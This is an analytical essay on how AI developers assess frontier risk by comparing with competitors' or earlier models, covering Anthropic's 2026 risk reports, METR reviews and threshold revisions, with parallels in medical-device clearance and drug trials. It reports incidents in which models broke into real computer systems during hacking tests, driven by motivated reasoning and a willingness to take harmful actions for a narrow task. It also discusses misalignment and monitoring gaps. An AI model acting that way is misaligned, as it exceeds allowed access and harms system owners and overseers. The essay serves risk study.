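The argument from a competitor's model is most persuasive when that model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed comparison of this kind by a developer in the sources considered so far. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers modified a version of the model for maximum capability in biology and compared it with three open-weight competitors (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

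In biology, the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, but its lead was usually small. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on one test and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on another. On a third test, the differences between it and all three competitors were within the margin of error. It was clearly better than its competitors only on a new set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. On most tests, at least one open-weight competitor scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss or better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier.

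OpenAI did not modify the competitors' models the way it modified gpt-oss, or give them the same tools. The study therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models, and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Because the error runs in that direction, the conclusion that gpt-oss added little is more credible. But the comparison had other weaknesses. Most tests used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones, and some had margins of error several percentage points wide. Test scores also miss differences such as how easy a model is to modify, which could matter a great deal to an attacker.

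The baseline changed during the work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late to be included in that analysis. Including them might have reduced the lead over the best open model, even though OpenAI's model would have been the same.

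The comparison with o3 served a different purpose, which was in effect to test the modified gpt-oss against an absolute limit. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on the cybersecurity tests. If o3 was below the threshold, the generally weaker gpt-oss probably was too. At the time, o3 was not OpenAI's most capable closed model, since the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology.

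A comparison with o3 is less useful for measuring how much an open release helps attackers. In the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse dangerous requests, to roughly estimate the most that attackers could get from the public version. An attacker who could not get past the public version's safeguards would gain much more from an equally capable open model than the test scores suggest, so the existing open models are the relevant baseline for that attacker.

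Wallace and colleagues gave comparisons more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could not meaningfully intervene after releasing the weights. They also warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach a High or Critical level without any clear jump, and recommended considering absolute risk as well. Releasing gpt-oss also permanently added another model to the baseline for later releases.

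*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, takes a more cautious approach to the same loss of control. It recommends setting capability thresholds lower for open models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open model and its developer can't monitor them. It also recommends judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do, rather than by its behaviour on release.

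The framework gives marginal risk a limited role. Under the framework, a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, and this comparison helps decide how thoroughly to review a release. Separate limits, called red lines, mark unacceptable outcomes. A developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line, even if a competitor's model has already crossed it. Developers should also check periodically whether the accumulated increases in risk call for a different threshold.

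For models that are neither clearly safe nor unacceptable, Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest alternatives to full release, such as giving access only to approved researchers. They cite GLM-5.3, whose developer first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Publishing weights can't be undone, so releasing a model in stages lets the developer stop before that step if the model adds more risk than expected.

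The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, because Concordia AI and Z.AI see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk more than closed release does. This reasoning compares two ways of releasing the same model. Another dangerous system could add to the risk of losing control whether its weights were open or closed, and if they were open, the developer could not shut down every copy.

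### A sudden race and a slow decline

Williams and colleagues describe two ways comparisons with competitors could erode safety standards across the industry. In a "race to the bottom", one company drops its safeguards and others quickly follow. In the slower "boiling frog" dynamic, each company makes small changes that seem justified at the time, and nobody notices the accumulated effect.

Suppose five companies receive equal numbers of dangerous requests, and each fails to block 1% of them. One company then cuts its safeguards and misses 20%, so 4.8% of dangerous requests get through across the industry. If the other four then cut their safeguards and miss 19% each, the industry figure rises to 19.2%. Those four are responsible for almost four-fifths of the increase from 1%, although each can say that a competitor's safeguards are worse.

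The example assumes that attackers stay with the company they already use. If they all moved to the model with the weakest safeguards as soon as it appeared, 20% of their requests would get through whether or not the other companies weakened their safeguards too. But if the first company later restored its safeguards, the figure would return to 1% only if the others had kept theirs. If the others had weakened theirs, attackers could move to one of them and 19% would still get through. A company that weakens its safeguards in response to a competitor therefore needs a plan to restore them when the competitor improves.

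Safeguards can weaken gradually even when no company is reckless. Suppose two companies each miss 2% of dangerous requests, and each overestimates the other's failure rate by 2 percentage points. The first believes the second misses 4%, so it lets its own rate rise to 3%, thinking it is still the safer of the two. The second then believes the first misses 5%, and lets its own rate rise to 4%. After ten such moves, one company misses 11% and the other 12%, although both tried to remain safer than their competitor. OpenAI requires the same of itself. It also requires itself to confirm the competitor's position rigorously, but this would prevent the decline only if its measurements were accurate enough.

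A sudden race is easier to detect than a slow decline, and Williams and colleagues expect it to provoke a faster public reaction. They think a government or regulator might have to intervene to stop a race. To detect a slow decline, somebody would have to monitor total risk over time, because the companies would look about equally safe if compared at any one moment.

Some commitments had weakened by mid-2026. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from commitments to pause. These findings are consistent with either kind of erosion, but they do not establish that a competitor's model caused it. Written commitments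 can also weaken while the safeguards stay in place, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. To identify the cause, outsiders would need to know how well each company's safeguards worked before and after its competitors changed theirs.

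## What the risk assessments published in 2026 show

Anthropic has published an unusually continuous record of how it judges its own risk. Between February and November 2026, it issued two company-wide risk reports and assessed several new models in separate documents. Most of these assessments start from an earlier one, so readers can follow the company's judgements from model to model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February is the first in the series. It covers all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable at the time. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from known chemical and biological weapons and from sabotage "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. Sabotage here means that a model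 with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The August report calls much the same danger "misalignment in high-stakes settings". A model is misaligned if it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers would reject.

The ratings are words rather than probabilities, so the risk can change considerably while the rating stays the same. If "very low" covered everything below 0.1% a year, the risk could grow from 0.01% to 0.09% without a new rating. Anthropic gives one indication of scale when it says that it prioritises forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. The size of such an increase depends on the starting likelihood. An increase of half would add 0.5 percentage points to a 1% likelihood and 5 percentage points to a 10% likelihood.

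Anthropic set out to describe both the marginal and the absolute risk of each danger. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. Absolute risk, as Anthropic uses the term, is the risk that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This hypothetical reveals harms that two equally careless companies could each disown, but the actual total risk could be far higher if competitors are more careless than Anthropic.

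### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's policy required a separate analysis in April. That analysis used the February report and Opus 4.6 as its baseline. In the system card, Anthropic found that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was effectively unchanged. It also judged that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

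Anthropic assessed misalignment in a separate document. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rates the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if it is more capable and people let it work with less supervision. Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at this level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

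Anthropic gave access to the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. However, it had begun using an early version widely inside the company on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review and six weeks before it published the assessment. Anthropic's exposure to possible sabotage of its own research began with that internal use.

In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. But if the more capable model is available only to selected partners, as Mythos Preview was, a new release can be well behind the frontier and still be the most dangerous model that an ordinary attacker can use. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of the risk that a public release adds.

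In June, Anthropic assessed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and again rated the risk from misalignment very low, but higher than for the models before Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had compared Mythos 5 only with Mythos Preview, it might have reported little change, and someone who read only the June assessment would not have learned of the rise in April.

| Assessment | Main comparison | Stated risk from misalignment | Decision on access |
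|---|---|---|---|
| February, Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's earlier models | Very low but not negligible | Remained in general use |
| April, Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 and the February report | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Selected partners only |
| June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview and the models before it | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | Fable 5 for general use, Mythos 5 for selected partners |
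| August, Mythos 5 and Model 2 | The February ratings, and Mythos 5 for Model 2 | Low | Model 2 for internal use only |

The August report introduced Model 2, which Anthropic had built after Mythos 5 and which its staff already used heavily. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no current plans to release the model.

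The hardest judgement in the November assessment of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 concerned automated research. Anthropic found that the model did not meet the threshold, a day before announcing that the company itself had met it. These findings can both be true, because a review of one model at a time can miss a change in the pace of development that several models produce together.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

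Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers the period to 15 July, presents its case on misalignment in numbered claims. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that those claims lead to a rating of "very low", and that Anthropic moved to "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents were a reason to be less certain.

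On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests of their hacking skills. In August it found a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions for these tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

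Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both problems, so the incidents mainly showed how much damage a known kind of misbehaviour could do when other protections failed.

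The higher rating in August reflects three changes. The models had become more capable, evidence had emerged that earlier ones had behaved worse than Anthropic knew, and the company had become less sure of its methods. Only the first is an increase in risk since February. The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. If Anthropic had found it at once, the February rating might have been higher and the later rise smaller. Rating Opus 4.6 again with the evidence available in August would show how much of the rise came from increased risk and how much from correcting the earlier estimate.

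Mowshowitz also points out that the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from any one source. One of the August claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as an outsider corrupting the training data, is "low". The report therefore could not support an overall rating better than "low", however Anthropic judged the incidents.

Late discovery also affected the assessment of weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in the filters lasted eleven months, and that the August report downgraded a verdict from February. Anthropic had introduced its stronger filters only in 2025, so the gap probably already existed when it published the February ratings. If so, part of the downgrade corrected a verdict that had been too favourable from the start.

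### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic thinks a new model is not dangerously misaligned partly because its earlier models were not. In its April assessment, it argues that earlier models, up to and including Opus 4.6, could not reliably hide dangerous goals across a very large number of uses. Anthropic would therefore expect to have seen warning signs if those models had consistently pursued such goals, and it saw none. It concludes that its way of developing models tends to produce ones without dangerous goals, at least when the new model is broadly similar to the old ones.

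According to the August report, experience with earlier models suggests that severe misalignment that is widespread in a model's behaviour but unnoticed is "unlikely" in the newer ones. Anthropic reaches the stronger conclusion of "very unlikely" only by adding evidence from its experiments with deliberately flawed training, its review of the training process, and tests of the models themselves.

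A standard rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how much the argument can support. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first failure after n successes as:

chance of failure next time = 1 / (n + 2)

After ten models without a serious problem, the rule gives about an 8% chance of one in the eleventh. If only the last two models are similar enough to count, the chance is 25%. These are not estimates for Claude, because the rule assumes that the models are alike and ignores all other evidence about them. They show why a short run of models without a serious problem is enough to call a problem in the next one "unlikely", but not enough to support a much stronger claim.

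Other evidence can lower these figures. If tests would catch four out of five cases of severe misalignment and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would cut the 8% to just under 2%, and the 25% to about 6%. But this calculation holds only if the tests and the past experience are independent. If the earlier models looked safe because the same tests had missed the same problem, a clean result for the new model adds little.

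The argument weakens when a new model differs greatly from the old ones. Anthropic acknowledged in April that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases, and gave the argument less weight for that reason. It had the same doubt about a related experiment, in which its researchers had found that small changes to Anthropic's normal training did not readily produce a model with consistent or well-hidden misalignment. They had used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable than Mythos Preview.

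Someone has to decide how similar two models must be for the same risk analysis to cover both. In its pilot risk report of 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5, as close enough to Opus 4. The answer can also depend on the measure. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of its predecessor, Mythos 5, on Anthropic's general index of capability, a gap he estimates at about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 was 12.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, scoring 62.8% to 50.3%, while the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%.

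Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz thinks that earlier jump was worth several ordinary releases, so most later improvements would look small compared with it.

A second weakness is that the absence of warning signs means less as models become more capable. If a dangerous model would show warning signs 90% of the time, seeing none cuts the odds that it is dangerous to a tenth of what they were, but if it would show them only half the time, seeing none only halves the odds. The August report also lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale as a limitation. If they do, even long experience with smaller models could be a poor guide to the next one.

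Anthropic also took about seven months to discover the January incident, and in that time it published assessments of Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz asks how confident the company can be that it would notice a model going badly wrong when it missed real break-ins during its own tests. A later search partly answers this. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The incidents also did not involve a model consistently pursuing hidden goals, which is what the argument is meant to exclude. But they are evidence that signs of a problem can go unseen for months, and that the company's record was less complete in February and April than it believed.

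This reasoning has the same structure as a review with a moving baseline, because it infers each model's safety partly from its predecessor's. If each release carried a 5% chance of an important property changing unnoticed, the chance of at least one such change over ten releases would be about 40%. Monitoring each model in use can replace the inference from its predecessor with direct evidence, but only if the monitoring lasts long enough before the next model is released. Anthropic's releases in 2026 were often two months apart or less.

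### METR's reviews

METR reviewed parts of both company-wide reports. In May it published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report. METR concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its rating of "very low", and considered the survey evidence weak. This is a criticism of Anthropic's argument, and the risk could still have been very low.

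METR (2026) issued an original review of the report and an updated one that anticipated changes Anthropic planned to make. Both versions include the criticism. METR relied partly on non-public material, so outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning. The review also covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which leaves out Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had been using for more than two months by May.

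The finding still mattered for the newer model, Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had written in April that the model did not dramatically change the picture in the February report. If that picture lacked adequate support, a small difference from it was not very reassuring, because any errors in the earlier assessment would carry over into the comparison.

METR had much better access for its review of the August section on the same subject, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not, but it was less confident than in earlier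 reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. METR's two findings are consistent, since an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, but METR was free to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. This moved it closer to METR's position, although it did not say that the July models had met the threshold.

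The August section on misalignment received a less extensive review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers changed some wording and clarified their methods at Anthropic's suggestion, but they did not change their conclusions.

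Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete. For example, Anthropic found the January incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and a reviewer who had read only the February report could not have known that those transcripts existed.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to speak of verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Outsiders could then apply one standard to every model in a series of ratings such as Anthropic's, even if the company's own standard had changed.

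### When the threshold changes

Anthropic revised its policy several times, from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 in July. The April system card described the threshold for automated research as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains exceeded the previous trend, but attributed them to causes other than AI's help with research. By August, Anthropic described the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

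The August wording makes the fixed baseline explicit, so a gradual acceleration spread over several reports would still count.

In other respects the July revision made thresholds harder to reach. The threshold for automated research no longer covers AI that only keeps research from slowing down. Anthropic restored the 2023 baseline for novel weapons, but Mowshowitz notes that under the new wording, only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts counts. He accepts this as the main scenario but worries about leaving out the others.

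A series of revisions can have exactly the same effect as a moving baseline. If C(n) is the measured capability of model n and T is the threshold, the model stays below it when:

C(n) < T

Now let the developer reset the threshold before each release, to an amount t above its latest model. T becomes C(n−1) + t, and the condition becomes:

C(n) − C(n−1) < t

Resetting the threshold after each model limits how much risk can rise from one model to the next, but not how much it can rise in total. Suppose the original threshold is 50 and successive models score 45, 53, 61 and 69. The second model would fail under the original threshold, but all four would pass if the developer reset the threshold each time to 10 points above the latest model.

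A revision can also correct a badly worded threshold, and outsiders can find it hard to tell this from a revision that excuses a model. A developer could show which it was by judging the same model under both wordings. If the verdict stays the same, the revision has not excused anything. If it changes, readers can at least see that the new wording changed it and weigh the reasons for the revision.

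Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. He would prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a case should not count, because the purpose of setting it in advance was to bind them later. Anthropic's announcement in November is evidence against his first prediction. The company declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, which it had rewritten four months earlier.

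### Restraint and risk creep in practice

Anthropic showed the clearest restraint in the series when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. It did so largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The system card states that Anthropic's policy did not require this decision. Cyberattacks are not among the four dangers that the February report rates, an omission that Mowshowitz finds odd in the August report too. The ratings changed very little in April, even though Anthropic imposed its tightest limit on access up to that point.

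The restriction also did not last long for models of this class. Fable 5 went on general release two months later, with safeguards that Anthropic had been developing in the meantime. The delay gave the company's partners time to repair important software, and may have reduced the danger substantially. But it only affected when and under what conditions the public got more capable models, not how capable those models could be.

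OpenAI made a similar choice in the summer. Axios reports that it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By that account, OpenAI was judging Astra against a level of danger fixed in advance, so Astra would not have passed just by being a small improvement over the previous model. The burden of proof matters as much as the baseline, because inconclusive tests will delay a release if the developer must rule out a dangerous capability, but not if it waits for proof of danger.

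Keeping Model 2 inside the company is weaker evidence. It prevents outsiders from misusing the model, but in its August report Anthropic considers a catastrophe from misalignment more likely to arise from internal use than from external use. Model 2 was already writing software and generating training data for the company. Anthropic's reasons for not releasing the model are also open to interpretation. Mowshowitz suggests it may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors.

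Anthropic told the public that the risk from misalignment had risen, whereas a company that compared each model only with the last could have kept reporting small differences. But the sequence of Anthropic's ratings still resembles risk creep, because the stated risk rose in April and again in August, and each time Anthropic judged that it could continue. Part of the August increase came from the late discovery of older problems, so the true risk may have started higher and risen more gradually than the ratings.

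Cotra notes that, between assessments, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety after the summer's incidents. Slowing training could limit the risk from internal use, which withholding a finished model cannot do. In late November, Anthropic also chose to stop the general release of new advanced models.

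## Approval by comparison in medical devices, drug trials and railways

Anthropic's ratings cover less than a year, but regulators of medical devices, drugs and railways have for decades approved new products by comparing them with existing ones. Researchers have traced one chain of comparisons between medical devices back more than fifty years.

### The 510(k) route for medical devices

Until 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not generally review medical devices before they went on sale. That year Congress divided devices into three classes by risk. It intended the makers of high-risk devices to apply for full approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. For most other devices, the maker only had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and show that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called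 the *predicate*. This is the 510(k) route, named after the section of the law that created it.

The FDA first checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, then whether it uses the same technology. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

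On paper, then, the standard allows no added risk. The baseline was also fixed at first, because the 1976 law required new devices to be compared with those sold before it passed. In 1990 Congress allowed comparisons with devices cleared since then, so each cleared device could become the predicate for the next. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that about a third of devices entering the market came through this route and 1% through full approval, while most of the rest were exempt from review.

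### A hip with 95 ancestors

DePuy's ASR XL was an artificial hip in which metal moved against metal. Congress had meant such high-risk implants to go through full approval, but let them use the 510(k) route until the FDA set new rules. In December 2012, the FDA had still not set those rules for 19 types of high-risk device.

DePuy obtained clearance for the ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two years later, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed another operation on the implant within five years. That was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the device worldwide.

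Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's predicates, and their predicates in turn, through 95 devices. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes their finding that the chain ended in three hip implants from before 1976. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hip implants.

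Returning to the fixed 1976 baseline would not have solved this problem, because the original hips were bad too. The registries detected the failure by comparing the ASR XL with all the hips surgeons were using, a much more demanding baseline than the earlier hips it was derived from.

DePuy had also compared different features of the hip with different predicates. The hip's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". Each comparison can be accurate without showing how the features work together.

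If 13% of patients with the new hip and 3% with ordinary hips needed another operation within five years, a direct trial would have needed only about 110 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main drawback would have been the time it took, although the Australian registry, which covered many more patients, showed a high rate of repeat operations after nine months.

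In 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. The FDA reports that, in follow-up studies, patients with these implants had significantly more cobalt and chromium in their blood than people without metal implants.

### Surgical mesh and recalled predecessors

Surgeons use mesh to repair hernias and other weakened tissue. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, examined all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, the earlier device it was compared with, which had entered the market about four and a half years before. But when they traced the chain back, they found a median of 33 ancestors over seven generations. Of the 400 earlier devices they found, 97% descended from six meshes sold before 1976. For the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, the public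 files contained no clinical data.

Makers had recalled three of the 400 because of design or material flaws that caused serious harm. Each had been on sale for three to five years before its recall, long enough for other makers to cite it. Of the 74 new meshes with known predicates, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the three.

That figure is less alarming than it looks. If 3 in 400 devices have a serious flaw, a mesh with 33 ancestors chosen at random has about a 22% chance of descending from at least one of them. A longer chain is more likely to include a bad product, but that doesn't establish that the new mesh has the same flaw. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* linked 32 of 51 recently approved hip devices to predecessors recalled for design problems, and the same caution applies to that finding.

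Stronger evidence comes from *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), which looked at whether the new devices themselves went wrong. The researchers started with 156 510(k) devices that were subject to the FDA's most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these, and 56 of the 127 had a predicate with the same kind of recall. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall later as matched devices whose predicates had none (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

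Some of this difference may arise because certain kinds of device are harder to make safe, though the matching should have reduced that effect. Serious recalls are also rare. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found them for 11 of 3,194 devices, or 0.3%. A 6.4-fold increase from that rate would bring the risk to about 2%.

Full approval doesn't eliminate the problem, partly because makers keep changing approved devices. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. In a study of 193 fully approved devices, reported by RAPS, Mooghali and colleagues at Yale found that most of what regulators could observe before approval did not predict recalls. Both results suggest that any review before sale, whether comparative or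 absolute, should be followed by monitoring.

*Predicate creep* is a gradual change in technology or use through repeated clearances. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot cleared in 2009, through a network of 50 devices from 15 FDA product categories, including retractors, operating tables and equipment that freezes tissue. Operating through robotic arms is very different from holding a retractor, yet the FDA never had to treat the robot as wholly new. Lefkovich and Rothenberg found that large jumps in complexity can occur when a maker combines features of several familiar devices.

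This could have happened without the FDA loosening its standard. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* compared the wording of devices' descriptions with the wording of their predicates' descriptions and found no sign that the standard had changed since 2003, if similar wording is a good guide.

### The Institute of Medicine's criticism and the FDA's reply

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether the 510(k) route protected patients well. Its committee concluded in 2011 that the route, with some exceptions, was not designed to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and could not do so as long as devices were judged by their equivalence to any previously cleared device. Nobody had systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices that began the chains of comparison. The Institute of Medicine also noted that the FDA had found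 equivalence in 99.5% of the new-technology cases it decided between 2005 and 2007.

The committee recommended replacing the route for moderate-risk devices with one that directly assessed safety and effectiveness, both before and after sale. It did not think unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and noted that long use gave some confidence in the older ones. But it found the data on devices in use too poor to support firm conclusions either way.

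Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency did not think the route should be eliminated, but was open to proposals for improving it. In 2018 the FDA considered publicising devices cleared on the basis of predicates more than ten years old, but later moved away from the idea. It explained in its draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) that an older implant may have a long safety record, whereas a newer software device may have better security. One of two recall studies described by MedTech Dive found that devices citing older predicates were less likely to have recalls, which supports the first of these points.

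The 2023 draft recommends choosing a predicate that was cleared using well-established methods, performs at least as well as expected, and has no unresolved safety problems or design-related recall. These recommendations are not binding, and by law a device is ineligible as a predicate only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. A device that its maker recalled voluntarily can still qualify.

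FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the draft as "under construction". In December 2025, the device maker Abbott and the industry group AdvaMed asked the agency to withdraw it, arguing that it went beyond the law and made requirements less predictable (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances*).

The FDA can move a type of device to the stricter route, and did so for mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina. The mesh had been sold for years on the basis of comparisons with earlier devices, but the stricter route required evidence about each product itself. In 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining makers to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough.

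### Drugs that may be slightly worse

Drug regulators often accept a new treatment that may be slightly worse than the current one, within an explicit limit. Researchers test whether it falls within that limit in a *non-inferiority trial*. Such a trial can make sense if the new treatment is cheaper, is easier to take or has fewer side effects, or if giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

Before the trial, researchers set a margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they will accept. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes two possible margins in American and European guidelines. One preserves some of the current drug's advantage over placebo, typically at least half. The other is the largest loss that is acceptable for patients. Researchers should use the narrower of the two.

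Suppose that 50% of patients recover on a placebo and 70% on the current drug. The drug's advantage is 20 percentage points, and preserving half of it gives a margin of 10. The new drug passes if

lower end of the 95% interval for (recovery with the new drug − recovery with the current drug) > −10 points

If 68% of patients recover on the new drug and the interval runs from 8 points worse to 4 points better, the drug passes. With only a few patients, the interval would be wider and the drug would fail with the same recovery rate. The company making the drug therefore has a reason to run a large trial.

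*Biocreep* can occur if the new drug becomes the comparison for the next trial. With the same 10-point margin each time, a second drug could lower the recovery rate to 60%, and a third to 50%, which is no better than placebo. But this worst case is very unlikely, because a drug that is 10 points worse has only a 2.5% chance of passing the test. The chance that two such drugs pass in a row is about 1 in 1,600.

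Smaller losses are a more realistic danger. In a trial with about 440 patients in each group, a drug exactly as good as the current one has a 90% chance of passing, and a drug 3 points worse has about a 62% chance. If five drugs in succession were each 3 points worse than the one before, the chance that all of them passed would be roughly 9%, and together they would have lost 15 of the original 20 points.

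Poorly run trials increase the chance of passing a drug that should fail. When patients in each group end up taking the other group's treatment, the two groups' results become more alike, just as AI use in a comparison group makes a model's uplift look smaller. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch, the chance of passing such a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If each had a 10% chance of passing, two drugs that were each 10 points worse would both pass about once in 100 attempts.

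A non-inferiority trial also has no internal check on whether it can detect a difference between treatments. *Through the looking glass* explains that a useless drug may look as good as an effective one if researchers measure recovery badly. European regulators suggest adding a placebo group where possible, which would reveal the mistake, but this is often unethical when an effective treatment exists.

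*A victim of its own progress*, on trials of drugs to prevent migraine, proposes basing the margin partly on the original trials that compared the first drug with a placebo. In its example, if drug B is 3 points worse than drug A, then drug C could be at most 7 points worse than B, or 10 points worse than A. However many trials followed, each new drug would have to preserve half of the first drug's benefit over placebo.

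### How often biocreep happens

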